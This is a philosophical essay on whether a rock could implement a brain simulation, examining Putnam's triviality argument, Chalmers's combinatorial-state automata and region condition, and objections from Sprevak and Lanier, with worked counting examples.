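By a simple count of states, a kilogram of quartz is large enough to contain a dial for a whole brain simulation. Suppose that the simulation stores its entire state in a petabyte of memory, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. It then has 2 to the power of 8 × 10¹⁵ possible states, and each one needs at least one physical state of its own. The dial would have enough positions if it consisted of 10¹⁶ tiny spots in the rock that could each either have a defect or not. A kilogram of quartz contains about three billion atoms for each spot.

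So a version of Putnam's result still holds even if one insists on counterfactuals: every system with a suitable clock and dial implements every FSA without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong way to describe a mind. An FSA without inputs has finitely many states, and each leads to exactly one next state, so it must eventually repeat itself. Its state diagram consists of one or more lines that run into loops, though several lines may join. The neuron's diagram is a loop of four states, with D leading into it. The brain simulation's diagram would be vastly larger, but it would have the same kind of structure, which a clock and a dial are enough to reproduce.

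This is a good reply, but it means the defender of computational sufficiency can no longer say that a mind is an FSA without inputs, and must find a richer description that a brain simulation satisfies and the rock does not. According to Chalmers, FSAs without inputs are so trivial that computer scientists almost never use them anyway.

### Adding inputs

An obvious improvement is to use an FSA with inputs. Suppose the neuron receives a pulse at some steps instead of a constant current. A pulse adds one unit of charge, and if no pulse arrives, the charge stays the same. After the neuron fires, its charge goes back to 0 whether or not a pulse arrives. The neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

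The clock can't match this neuron. Suppose [2, 1] is labelled 1. The next state should be labelled 2 if a pulse arrives and 1 if not. But the clock moves to [3, 1] either way, so [3, 1] would need both labels. Combining physical states into larger sets doesn't help, since every state in a set must respond correctly to every possible input.

Chalmers thinks inputs make these automata much better suited to describing people, because people would have behaved differently if the world had been different. He argues that such automata can describe even someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed but can still think, because the inputs could be signals in the optic nerve or the visual cortex instead of light or sound. The person's internal state would still change in the right way if such signals arrived.

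A brain simulation could be even more isolated. If the programmers also simulate a world for the brain to live in, the program needs no inputs, although the simulated brain still receives signals from the simulated world. Describing the whole program as a single FSA leaves out those signals. Chalmers's other answer to the case of the paralysed person, which is to describe the brain by its interacting components, would also include them.

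Putnam knew that his theorem could not cover FSAs with inputs and outputs without some change, because we can't label inputs and outputs however we like. For example, we can't count warmth on the side of a rock as a typed question and silence as the answer. So he made a weaker claim. If a system already produces the right outputs in response to its inputs, we can label its internal states as before, and it then implements any FSA with that behaviour. This claim doesn't cover a rock, because a rock doesn't respond to typed questions with the right answers.

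The weaker claim would still damage the computational view. Functionalists believe that a mind depends on a system's internal organisation, and they have usually contrasted this with behaviourism, which defines a mind by what the system is disposed to do. If any system with the right behaviour also has the right internal organisation, the contrast disappears. Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism.

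How far the rock can be ruled out depends on what may count as an input. Shagrir explains that if inputs and outputs are simply whatever plays the right role, one can label them as freely as internal states, and almost every object implements every automaton again. Scheutz gives such a construction, treating the outer surface of an object such as a wall as where inputs arrive. Since the conditions at the surface never repeat either, he can label those in each interval with the input the automaton is due to receive, and label the interior to match. He argues that this satisfies both of Copeland's conditions for a genuine match, though he concludes only that philosophers still lack an adequate theory of implementation. His claim is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's requirements. If an input consists of the light and heat that reached the wall in one particular minute, the labelling is no reason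 to think that a different input in that minute would have had the right effect.

Chalmers makes the same complaint about Putnam's weaker claim. The labels cover the inputs the system received, but implementation also depends on how its internal state would have changed in response to other inputs. A system with the right behaviour might have nothing inside that corresponds to those changes. If its internal states follow a clock, they will be the same whatever the input.

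### A record of every input

Once again Chalmers finds a way to repair the argument. Suppose that a system has an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A notebook will do, if the system writes down *p* whenever a pulse arrives and *n* whenever none does. One then labels each possible page with the state that the neuron would be in after those inputs:

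| Page of the notebook | Neuron's state |
| --- | --- |
| blank | 0 |
| *n* | 0 |
| *p* | 1 |
| *np* | 1 |
| *pn* | 1 |
| *pp* | 2 |
| *pnp* | 2 |
| *ppp* | F |

The labelling conflict that ruled out the clock can't occur here, because a pulse takes the page *p* to *pp* and no pulse takes it to *pn*, and these different physical states can have different labels. Any page labelled 1 will lead to a page labelled 2 if a pulse arrives, including pages that nobody ever writes. As before, formal states that the neuron can't reach from its starting point get their own position on a dial. All the internal transitions are therefore correct, including the counterfactual ones. If the system also produces the right output after every possible sequence of inputs, it implements the automaton.

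For the neuron, something in the system has to work out when to output a 1, and a notebook alone can't do that. But some automata have outputs that require no working out. Chalmers imagines one that receives a number and carries out a long calculation to find out whether it is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and whatever the result. Another automaton always outputs 0 without calculating anything, so nobody could tell the two apart by their inputs and outputs. By the argument about the notebook, a device that always outputs 0 implements the primality tester if it has a dial and a record of its inputs.

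Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it, at least for FSAs. A rule that disqualified the notebook because the device would output 0 without it might also disqualify the calculations in the real primality tester, since they make no difference to its output either.

The construction also makes some rock-like objects count as implementations again. The paralysed person can be treated as an automaton with inputs but no outputs. An object that has a dial and keeps a separate mark for each input would implement this automaton, since there are no outputs to match. A lump of clay that somebody pokes with either of two sticks might qualify, if pokes may stand for signals in the optic nerve. Chalmers says that panpsychism is no longer a danger at this stage, because most objects don't have the right behaviour. That is true for minds that control a body, but for minds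 that don't, whether the danger remains depends heavily on the restrictions on inputs.

Even with ordinary outputs, functionalism comes close to behaviourism. If two people behave identically in all circumstances, and each carries a dial and a video camera that records their inputs, then each implements every FSA with that behaviour. Nobody would expect the camera and the dial to affect their minds.

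Chalmers adds a separate argument that requires no such equipment. By a standard theorem, any two FSAs with the same input-output behaviour both implement some simpler FSA that also has that behaviour. For the primality tester and the device that always outputs 0, the simpler FSA has one state. Suppose that when a system implements two FSAs, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler one, any mind comes from the simpler one. The extra structure would then be irrelevant, like whether a light switch is brass or plastic. It follows that any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mind. A functionalist who rejects this conclusion has to give up either that assumption or the idea that FSAs are the right description of a mind.

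The most extreme case is a giant lookup table, which Ned Block discussed in 1981. The table lists every possible series of inputs and the output a certain person would give in response to each. A machine using the table only keeps its place in it and reads off the next output. But that place is different for every series of inputs, so the table contains an input memory. By the argument above, the machine therefore implements any FSA that describes the person.

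Nobody could build a table that covers every possible series of inputs over 270 steps. Even with only two possible inputs at each step, the last step alone would need about 2 × 10⁸¹ entries, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A notebook that records only the series that actually arrives needs just 270 letters.

A finite table also gives no outputs past its last entry, so it fails some of the automaton's conditionals. Chalmers asks whether a human being, whose life is also finite, does any better. He finds it troubling enough that an infinite table would be as conscious as we are, and he blames this on FSAs having states with no parts. An FSA represents the whole state of a person's brain at one moment with a single label, and a place in a table can have that label even though nothing in it corresponds to any particular neuron.

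## Why matching a brain simulation part by part asks much more

Chalmers responds to the lookup table by describing a brain as many parts that affect one another, instead of giving its whole state one label. He introduces an abstract machine for this purpose, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). He compares its components to the cells of a cellular automaton, or to the squares on the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time.

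A CSA's state is a list, or vector, of components:

> S = [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]

Each component has a finite number of possible values. There may also be inputs, I₁ to Iₖ, and outputs, O₁ to Oₘ. An FSA has one rule for its whole state, but a CSA has a separate rule for each component and each output:

> next Sᵢ = gᵢ(S₁, …, Sₙ, I₁, …, Iₖ)
>
> Oⱼ = hⱼ(S₁, …, Sₙ, I₁, …, Iₖ)

A rule may take account of every component, but in practice it often depends on only a few.

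Three simplified neurons, A, B and C, make a small CSA without inputs. Each is either firing (1) or silent (0). A fires next if C is firing now, B fires next if A is firing now, and C fires next if A and B are both firing now. If we write the three values in the order A, B, C, the complete table is:

> 000 → 000, 001 → 100, 010 → 000, 011 → 100,
>
> 100 → 010, 101 → 110, 110 → 011, 111 → 111

Starting from 110, the circuit goes through 011, 100 and 010 and then falls silent for good. Starting from 111, it fires for ever.

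According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a CSA if it meets three conditions:

1. The system contains a distinct physical region for each component.
2. A mapping assigns the physical states of each region to the values of its component, and similar mappings cover any inputs and outputs.
3. For every line of the CSA's table, if the regions and inputs are in states that map to the left-hand side, this causes the regions to enter states that map to the right-hand side and to produce the right outputs.

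The third condition is a strong conditional, as it was for FSAs. The first, the region condition, is new. In the example, the system must have a separate place for each of A, B and C.

Inputs are optional, so a CSA can also describe a completely paralysed person or a simulated brain sealed inside a simulated world.

### Why each part needs its own place

In principle, an FSA can do anything a CSA can. Sprevak shows this by turning a CSA's vector into a single number. One takes the prime numbers in order, raises each to the value of the corresponding component, and multiplies the results. For the three neurons, 110 becomes 2¹ × 3¹ × 5⁰, which is 6, and 011 becomes 15. The run from 110 becomes 6, 15, 2, 3, 1. This loses no information, because every whole number has only one prime factorization, but the states no longer appear to have parts.

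A clock and a dial can therefore match this circuit if the only requirement is that the whole states follow the table. Four positions of the dial are enough to include all eight states:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | 110 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 000 |
| Dial at 2 | 101 | 110 | 011 | 100 | 010 |
| Dial at 3 | 001 | 100 | 010 | 000 | 000 |
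| Dial at 4 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

Without the region condition, we can also find neurons in this rock. We define "A is firing" as the set of all physical states whose label begins with 1. With the dial at 1, that means the clock is at 1 or 3. With the dial at 2, it means the clock is at 1, 2 or 4, and so on. We define B and C in the same way from the second and third digits. Every component now has physical states of its own, and every line of the table holds as a strong conditional. Chalmers shows that this works for any CSA. A system that implements the FSA we get by treating each whole state as a single label also implements the CSA, unless we require the components to be physically separate.

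These neurons even respond correctly to interference. Suppose the clock is at 2 and somebody moves the dial from 2 to 3. The label changes from 110 to 100, so B has stopped firing while A and C are unchanged. At the next tick the rock goes to 010, as the table requires. But the same movement of the dial silences A when the clock is at 1 and C when it is at 3, so no part of the rock can be identified as B.

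This explains why philosophers still disagree about whether counterfactuals are enough. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions the argument that one can map even a computation's full counterfactual structure onto a physical system, because one can define states as arbitrary disjunctions, such as "dial at 1 and clock at 1 or 3". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises a related worry about theories that treat causes as things one can change to change something else. On a minimal version of such a theory, a match through an elaborate translation looks flawless, because it gives perfect control over the physical system for every what-if question about the computation. The rock with the dial is a simple example. Sprevak points out that Chalmers at first thought the counterfactual requirements were enough to block triviality arguments.

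The region condition rules out this rock because A, B and C all depend on the same clock and dial. The rock still fails if each neuron has its own region, with its own clock and dial. From state 110, where A and B are firing and C is silent, C should fire next. If A had been silent and everything else the same, C should have stayed silent. But the clock in C's region advances in the same way whatever happens in A's region, so one of these conditionals must be false.

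### Counting the matches

A count shows how much the region condition adds. Three parts with two values each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 whole states. A table gives each state one of the eight as its successor, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible tables. If a physical device has exactly eight states and follows one fixed table, how many of the possible tables could it be said to implement?

If we may label the device's whole states however we like, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight labels. Each gives one table, and some may give the same one, so the device implements at most 40,320 tables, or about one in 416 of all possible tables. Relabelling preserves only the shape of the state diagram. For the three-neuron circuit, that shape is one state that leads to itself and seven more that eventually run into a dead end.

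If we must label the device part by part, we have far fewer choices. We can assign A, B and C to the three regions in 6 ways. In each region, we can choose which of the two states counts as firing, which gives 8 ways for all three. The device therefore implements at most 48 of the possible tables, or about one in 350,000.

The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten two-valued parts have 1,024 whole states, and the number of possible tables has 3,083 digits. Labelling whole states freely allows at most 1,024! of these tables, a number with 2,640 digits. Requiring the whole table to be right, including the lines that never come up, therefore already excludes all but about one table in 10⁴⁴³. Labelling that respects the parts allows at most 10! × 2¹⁰ tables, or about 3.7 billion.

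This count doesn't rule out a rock matching a brain simulation. It applies only to a device with exactly as many physical states as the table has formal ones, so that each label goes to one state. A rock has vastly more states, and we can group them in many ways. With enough spare states, the clock and dial can match all 16,777,216 tables. The region condition prevents us from grouping states of the whole rock, but each region also has many states of its own. If we may group those freely, we might be able to rebuild Putnam's argument one region at a time.

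A small fraction also doesn't rule out the simulation of a mind, because one table in 10⁴⁴³ still leaves a 2,640-digit number of tables, and the simulation might be one of them. Chalmers expects most systems to implement several automata, and he claims only that a complex CSA will have few implementations. Even 48 would be too many for anyone who, unlike Chalmers, thinks that a physical system should implement just one computation.

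### Records that triple in size

Chalmers looks for a way to rebuild the argument under the region condition. Giving each region an input memory, like the notebook that records every pulse, is not enough, for the same reason that the separate clocks failed. Suppose the three regions are in states p, q and r, and each adds the latest input to its own record. Region C's record is the same whether A is firing or silent, so no labelling of it will make C depend on A.

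The labelling works only if each region records the states of all the others. If there are no inputs, the regions go from p, q and r to:

> pqr, pqr, pqr

We label these records by following the circuit's rules. In region C, the record pqr counts as firing if p in region A and q in region B both counted as firing. In region A, the same record counts as firing if r in region C did. Every combination of states leaves a different record, so the conditionals all hold, including those for combinations that never occur. But region C has only copied the other regions' states without combining them, and whoever chose the labels worked out whether each record counts as firing.

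The records quickly become too long to fit in the rock. Each region's record starts as one letter and triples in length at each step, so after 100 steps it has 3¹⁰⁰ letters, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Even if each letter took up just one atom, a kilogram of quartz would run out of atoms on the 53rd step.

Chalmers argues that any false implementation of this sort must grow in the same way. Suppose there are n components with k possible values each. To be sensitive to every combination, each component needs kⁿ possible values after one step. These components can again vary independently, so after another step each needs k to the power of n² values, and so on. An object that can store kᵐ different values has a size roughly proportional to m, so the system grows by a factor of n at every step.

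This argument assumes that a region of limited size can store only a limited amount of information. If an atom's position could carry infinitely many digits, one atom might hold the entire record. Quantum mechanics gives good reason to doubt that a small object of limited energy can do this, but Chalmers admits a related point, that nobody can rule out an infinitely rich structure inside every proton.

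Given that assumption, the argument excludes rocks and any other objects built on this plan that could exist in our universe, but not an object in an imaginary universe with unlimited room. Chalmers finds this troubling, since the ever-growing object doesn't seem to have the right structure either. He considers accepting that so large an object really does implement every computation, just as Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book. The object would then have every possible mind if computation is sufficient for a mind as a matter of logic, but not necessarily if it is sufficient only because of the laws of our universe, which forbid such an object.

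On reflection he would rather exclude them. He suggests requiring either that a single uniform mechanism underlie each transition, rather than a huge list of unrelated cases, or that the physical states be causally relevant to what follows. He admits that it isn't obvious how to state either requirement precisely.

### What a brain simulation demands

The three-neuron circuit is far too simple to be a candidate for a mind. Wyrd Smythe's *Causal Topology*, a blog post about Chalmers's theory, cites Wikipedia's figures of 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 7,000 connections per neuron, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion connections in total. Smythe then reduces the computer's workload by assuming 50 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each, for a total of 250 trillion.

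A CSA for this brain could have one component per neuron or, as Smythe prefers, one per connection. At 64 bits per component, the state vector takes up 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, or two petabytes, if the components are connections, and only 400 gigabytes if they are neurons. Neither figure includes the program or the description of the wiring.

A kilogram of quartz has nearly two billion atoms for each of those 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, so it has plenty of room for the regions. But the regions would also have to depend on one another in the right way. In the version with one component per neuron, a neuron with 5,000 incoming connections, each of which either carries a pulse or doesn't, can receive 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ different combinations of pulses, a number with 1,506 digits. The region for that neuron must respond correctly to every one of them. A computer can do this with a short piece of code that adds up the weighted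 signals and compares the total with a threshold, because the same code works for all the combinations. This is the kind of uniform mechanism that Chalmers has in mind.

A part-by-part match must also reproduce the absence of connections. Fifty billion neurons make about 2.5 × 10²¹ ordered pairs, and only one pair in ten million has a connection. For every other pair, changing only the first neuron must not affect the second at the next step. In quartz, however, atoms push on their neighbours. The labels might hide most of this influence, since a region can change physically and keep the same label. But they would have to hide exactly the influences that the simulated brain lacks and preserve those it has.

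The record-keeping trick soon needs too many atoms at this scale. If one atom again holds one value, 50 billion regions need 50 billion atoms at the start. After one step, each region has to store 50 billion values, so together they need 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, which a kilogram of quartz can still supply. After two steps they need 1.25 × 10³² atoms, or about four million kilograms of quartz. By the seventh step they need more atoms than the observable universe is thought to contain. If each region recorded only the 5,000 neurons connected to it, the number would grow more slowly, but the kilogram would still run out of atoms after about four steps.

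Smythe doubts that a computer itself passes this test. He points out that the memory cells holding the simulated neurons' states have no connections to one another. In a brain, one neuron acts directly on the next, whereas a computer's processor fetches a number, follows an instruction and stores another number somewhere else. He compares this to the difference between pulling a cord to ring a bell and handing someone a coded note telling them to ring it. Both methods ring the bell, but through quite different causal chains.

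Chalmers's conditions don't require direct contact, though. If the memory cells for one neuron had held a different number, the processor would have stored a different number for the neurons it connects to. Chalmers makes this point about Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man carries out a program by hand. Although the man moves the marks on paper from state to state, the marks still depend reliably on one another, as silicon chips or neurons do. The coded note also passes this test if its recipient reliably rings the bell when the note contains that instruction and not otherwise. This answers the question about implementation, but whether such an indirect process could also produce experience is a separate question.

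A computer can still violate the region condition, because operating systems move data around in memory and the number for one neuron may be in different places at different times. Chalmers noticed this and suggested either loosening the condition or defining implementation in two stages. In the two-stage version, the computer implements a complicated CSA whose components are its memory cells and processor registers, each with a fixed region, and that CSA has a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one for the brain. This option depends heavily on which mathematical relations are allowed. If any relation were allowed, a rock could implement some CSA of its own, and the second stage could relate that CSA to the one for the brain.

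### Sprevak's objections

According to *Computation in Context*, no response to Putnam and Searle has won general agreement, including Chalmers's. Sprevak objects that Chalmers's response doesn't cover every kind of computation, leaves the idea of a mapping unclear, and fails to stop triviality arguments.

Chalmers says that one can redescribe any computation as a CSA, so a theory of implementation for CSAs covers every computation. Sprevak replies that the redescription keeps what a machine computes but can lose how it does so. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head must pass every square in between. In the CSA version, the head and the tape become entries in one long vector, and any entry can affect any other in a single step. One could add rules to restore these features, but other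 kinds of machine, including several models that cognitive scientists use, would need different rules. Sprevak's examples include MOSAIC, a model of how people control their movements, which uses differential equations and has no fixed steps.

This is a serious objection to CSAs as a general theory of computation, but it matters less for the question about the rock. A digital simulation of neurons is already a list of components with a rule for each, so describing it as a CSA loses little. The objection also suggests that Chalmers's conditions leave out some requirements for true implementation, and adding them would make it harder for a rock to qualify.

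Sprevak's complaint about mappings is more abstract. If a mapping links a physical object to a mathematical one, then implementation seems to require that mathematical objects exist, which many philosophers deny. Mappings might also depend on minds, in which case nobody could use computation to explain what a mind is. But measurement relies on the same kind of mapping, and few people think this makes a rock's weight depend on a mind. Sprevak accepts that the difficulty is general, but points out that Chalmers keeps representation out of his theory because of equally general doubts about representation.

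Sprevak's last objection would let the rock implement the CSA after all. We pick as many neighbouring regions of the rock as the CSA has components. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's proof we can label its successive states with those of any FSA. We then treat events at the borders between regions as inputs and outputs, and label those freely too. The regions now go through the right values together, and each region's next value supposedly depends on the values of the others through the borders. Every component has a distinct region, so the region condition is satisfied. Scheutz similarly labels a wall's outer surface, but Sprevak applies the idea inside the rock.

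As it stands, this gives only a trace. Suppose the regions are labelled 110, so that C fires next. If region A had been in a state labelled 0, the vibrations at its border would probably have been different, and region C would have ended up in a different state. The construction gives that state no label, let alone the label for silence. Sprevak says it isn't hard to add the counterfactual transitions, but he doesn't give the details. The obvious method is to put an input memory in each region, but each region's inputs are now the states of the others, so the records would multiply just as they do in Chalmers's giant. Sprevak mentions that Peter Godfrey-Smith has found a triviality result that needs even less than an input memory and a dial, but he cites it for automata with inputs and outputs, not for CSAs under the region condition. So this objection seems to me to fail for a real rock,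 unless somebody finds a more compact way to store the differences.

Sprevak is more convincing when he argues that the region condition excludes too much. Radio stations broadcast on different frequencies through the same space, and a computer could store different components in the same way. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, where different pulses passed through the same place at different times. Both kinds of system compute, but their components do not occupy distinct regions. Chalmers himself had said that a weaker form of independence might be enough.

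But if components may share a region, the normal modes of a quartz crystal become candidate components. In the harmonic approximation, the modes don't affect one another, so they can't match a circuit in which C depends on A and B. Anharmonic forces do make them interact, but there's no reason to expect the interactions to follow the wiring of a brain. Sharing a region would no longer rule the modes out, but they probably still don't give the crystal the causal structure of a brain simulation.

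Chalmers's theory needs a definition of independence that allows radio frequencies and moving data but rules out neurons defined by a clock and a dial. Sprevak thinks this independence is the most important idea in the theory and that nobody has yet defined it properly. He suggests that it depends on what the physical features represent, but Chalmers wanted to avoid relying on representation.

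## Why a match between a rock and some possible computer proves little

One can match a rock to a brain simulation indirectly, through a possible computer. Engineers have built computers from gears, relays and vacuum tubes as well as silicon, and aliens might use designs that no human has thought of. With so many possible designs, for any given rock there is presumably a possible computer whose inner workings are isomorphic to the rock's. Aliens could simulate brains on their computers, just as we could on ours. If a computer with the rock's inner workings can run a brain simulation, it seems arbitrary to say that the rock can't.

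This argument looks better than Putnam's in one way, because it doesn't seem to rely on labels that somebody made up afterwards. The alien computer's encoding might strike us as bizarre, but to the aliens it would be as ordinary as using high voltage for 1 is to us. The argument also starts from a belief that supporters of the computational view already hold, that a computer's material doesn't matter.

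### Searching through all possible computers

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes an argument of this kind in *Mindless Thought Experiments*. He supposes that a program could be equivalent to your brain, then imagines a sensor that records the position of every raindrop in a storm as a list of numbers. A program is also a list of numbers, so he imagines searching through all possible computers up to some enormous size until he finds one that would run the list of raindrop positions as your brain's program. In *Jaron's World*, his version for *Discover* magazine, the computers come from an "Ultimate Computer Store", and data from a single hailstorm is a word processor on one machine and tax software on another.

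A small example shows why a search like this succeeds. Suppose the rain gives the number 0110 and the brain's program is 1011. A computer that flips the first, second and fourth digits of its input will turn the rain's number into the brain's program. If the tax program is 0001, a computer that flips the last three digits will turn the same number into that. There are sixteen ways to choose which of four digits to flip, and together they turn any four-digit number the rain gives into every possible four-digit program. So we learn nothing about the storm from the search's success, and whoever carries out the search must already know the brain's program to recognise the right computer.

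*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) explains that engineers who build a computer choose the map from its physical variables to its logical ones, and changing the machine's dynamics then changes the computation. Lanier's search works in the opposite direction, since the weather fixes the dynamics and only the reader of the data can vary.

Lanier expects critics to say that the rain is only a passive program and that the computer does all the computing. So he measures a larger storm and finds a new computer that reads the storm as both the brain's program and the first computer running that program. If critics reply that this is like a computer that nobody turns on, he records the raindrops' motions over time and looks for a computer that reads them as your brain changing. Finally, because the raindrops don't influence one another, he replaces them with a swarm of asteroids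 that attract one another by gravity. He says that the interactions within a physical system now perform your mind's computation.

A rock is already at this last stage, since its atoms push on one another. But the attraction between the asteroids adds less than it seems to, because the search uses only the sensor's record of their paths, which it matches to the brain. The search would have worked just as well if small rockets had moved the asteroids along the same paths. If one asteroid had started a kilometre to the left, gravity would have changed the paths of the others, but there is no reason to think the new paths would have matched what your brain would have done with one neuron in a different state.

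Lanier complains that rules meant to exclude his examples become so strict that they exclude the brain too. Under one rule he mentions, only the smallest physical system isomorphic to a conscious algorithm can be conscious. Brains almost certainly fail that test because they contain a lot of material that the algorithm doesn't need. This is a fair objection to that rule, but not to a rule about what would have happened in other circumstances. A brain can easily meet that kind of rule, because if one neuron had been silent, the neurons it connects to would have received different signals. Lanier isn't trying to show that storms are conscious, and says he doesn't know for certain where consciousness is.

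The computer that matches the rock is only a possible one, and somebody may have to build it before any simulation happens. Lanier argues against this in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, which uses a meteor shower instead of rain. He imagines a computer, Ralph, that reads the shower as a set of brains and their surroundings. Turning Ralph off doesn't affect the meteors, so Lanier suggests that the program should exist equally well if Ralph is only hypothetical. But turning off an oven doesn't affect the recipe either, and the cake still stops baking. Because the meteors carry on as before, there is reason to think that Ralph was running the program.

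### Which comes first, the rock or the computation

The argument about alien computers depends on confusing two statements:

Even if every rock matches some possible computer, it does not follow that every rock matches one that is running this brain simulation.

The variety of possible computers supports the first statement, but the argument depends on the second, in which somebody has chosen the computation before looking at the rock. A locksmith could make a lock to fit any piece of metal, even a bent spoon. But that doesn't mean the spoon will open your front door, because that lock was made before anyone looked at the spoon.

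The first statement is so weak that an exact duplicate of the rock would make it true, provided someone called the duplicate a computer. Requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't help much. *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* points out that a rock would still implement an automaton with a single state. The first statement therefore supports only limited pancomputationalism.

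Stathis Papaioannou ran into the same difficulty in September 2006 on the Everything List, an internet discussion group. He began with the principle that very different hardware can implement equivalent computations, and concluded that "by extension" the vibrating atoms in a rock implement any computation under the right interpretation. But a computation that can run on many kinds of hardware can't necessarily run on every kind. Similarly, keys of brass, steel or plastic might all open your front door, but a spoon wouldn't. Papaioannou himself hadn't decided whether his conclusion was more absurd than the idea that a computation can be conscious at all.

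Even if the alien computer that matches the rock is general-purpose, meaning that it can run any program that fits in its memory, the rock need not be running a brain simulation. Two laptops of the same model can have identical wiring while one runs a brain simulation and the other a card game. To be running the simulation, the rock would have to match a laptop with that program in its memory, not just the laptop's wiring. There is also no reason to expect the computer that matches a given rock to be general-purpose. Papaioannou himself said that a rock would be no use as a general-purpose computer unless somebody built another one to interpret its vibrations.

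### What the match would have to cover

The argument is valid if we assume the second statement. Whether we should believe that statement depends on what it means for the alien computer to match the rock.

Suppose a match means only that the rock and the computer go through corresponding sequences of states. It then covers only a trace, the one sequence that actually occurred, and has the same weakness as Putnam's labelling. If one simulated neuron had been silent, the computer would have responded differently and appropriately, but the match doesn't show what the rock would have done. A passage that Evgenii Rudnyi posted to the Everything List describes a rock's innumerable atoms jiggling very fast on springy bonds and receiving gravitational and electromagnetic signals from the whole universe. It concludes that the rock's inner dynamics "mirror any sequence of mental states" that a brain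 might go through. This activity provides plenty of physical states to label, but labelling them still doesn't show what the rock would have done under other conditions.

Suppose instead that the match covers the counterfactual transitions between parts. Let *g* map the rock to the alien computer, and let *h*, the aliens' encoding, map their computer to the brain simulation. If both preserve the way the parts depend on one another, applying *g* and then *h* maps the rock directly to the simulation, and we no longer need the aliens. Their computer can match the rock and run the simulation only if the rock already has the simulation's causal structure, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If the simulation has 50 billion neurons, then 50 billion regions of the rock must already respond to one another in the right way.

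An assumption as strong as the conclusion can still be useful if there is independent evidence for it. But the only evidence here is that computers can be very different from one another, which gives us no reason to think that every possible structure could run a particular program.

A clock and a dial can match every transition between the simulation's whole states, including counterfactual ones, without having parts that correspond to neurons. Aliens could build a machine that works this way, and some rocks might match it. But if the region condition is right, this match wouldn't show that the rock implements the simulation, because the alien machine doesn't implement it either, even if the aliens bought it as a computer.

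Unusual encodings don't avoid the problem. Bruno Marchal (2008) told the same discussion group that he saw no "working digitalness" in a rock. He suspected that people were misled because a point moving along a line passes over descriptions of every computation. Any string of digits is the decimal expansion of some number, so the point passes a number whose digits record an entire brain simulation. But a description of a computation, Marchal said, is not necessarily a computation. Brent Meeker objected that a computer's 0s and 1s are only approximately low and high voltages, and suggested counting an atom's motion as 0 below some value and 1 above it.

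A digital computer is made of continuously varying stuff, as Meeker rightly says, but its circuits treat every voltage in the high range alike. A rock follows dependable rules only at the level of its atoms' exact positions and speeds. Aliens could read the atoms as 0s and 1s, but they would not usually find a fixed rule that takes one pattern to the next.

### A rock with four states

A much smaller machine shows how a match can look good and still fail. It has two cells, *x* and *y*, each containing 0 or 1. At every step it simultaneously replaces *x* with *x* AND *y*, which is 1 only if both cells contain 1, and *y* with *x* XOR *y*, which is 1 only if the cells differ. This amounts to counting the 1s in the cells and writing the total in binary. So 11 becomes 10, which is two in binary, and 10 becomes 01. Both 01 and 00 stay the same.

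An imaginary rock cycles through the states r0, r1, r2 and r3, in that order. We can let r0 stand for 11, r1 for 10, and both r2 and r3 for 01.

| Rock's transition | Labels | Machine's rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r0 → r1 | 11 → 10 | 11 → 10 | match |
| r1 → r2 | 10 → 01 | 10 → 01 | match |
| r2 → r3 | 01 → 01 | 01 → 01 | match |
| r3 → r0 | 01 → 11 | 01 → 01 | no match |

Someone who watched the rock only from r0 to r3 would see it carry out the computation perfectly. But at the fourth step, the rock returns to 11 while the machine stays at 01. No state of the rock corresponds to 00, so nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule 00 → 00.

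Better labels won't help. The rock returns to its starting state every four steps, so under a correct labelling its label must return to the starting one too. But the machine never returns to 11 or 10 once it has left. The only labellings that get all four of the rock's transitions right label every state 01 or every state 00, and under these the rock implements only a machine that never changes state.

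This rock still matches a possible computer, though not the one we started with. A two-bit counter goes 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, and we can pair its four states one to one with r0, r1, r2 and r3. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables for a two-bit machine, and only the six that loop through all four states match the rock one to one, if we count whole states and ignore the two cells.

Meeker (2006) had already made a point similar to Papaioannou's in *computationalism and supervenience*, arguing that if a rock's states were just 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, information theory would rule out the rock calculating pi. If each of the two states has a fixed meaning, the sequence of meanings must either alternate or stay constant, but the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern. A computer interpreting the rock's states could still produce pi, but then the computer would be doing the calculation.

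Real rocks have far more than four states, and if Putnam is right they never repeat one. Suppose the imaginary rock went from r3 to r4, r5 and so on forever. We could label all the later states 01, and every transition would then be correct. But the rock would still have no state labelled 00, and nothing in it would correspond to the machine's two cells. In the machine, we can change *x* from 1 to 0 without changing *y*, but we have not yet identified any part of the rock as *x*.

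### When a match carries over

If A is isomorphic to B, and B is isomorphic to C, then A is isomorphic to C, provided that both matches concern the same structure in B. A chain of matches can therefore show that a rock implements a CSA only if every match in the chain uses the same parts, states and interactions.

The chain of matches easily breaks when its links involve different parts of the computer. Many laptops keep time with a quartz crystal much like the one in a watch, so a quartz watch can match a laptop's timekeeping circuit tick for tick. The laptop may also be running a brain simulation, but the watch isn't, because it matches only the timekeeping circuit and the simulation depends on the processor and memory.

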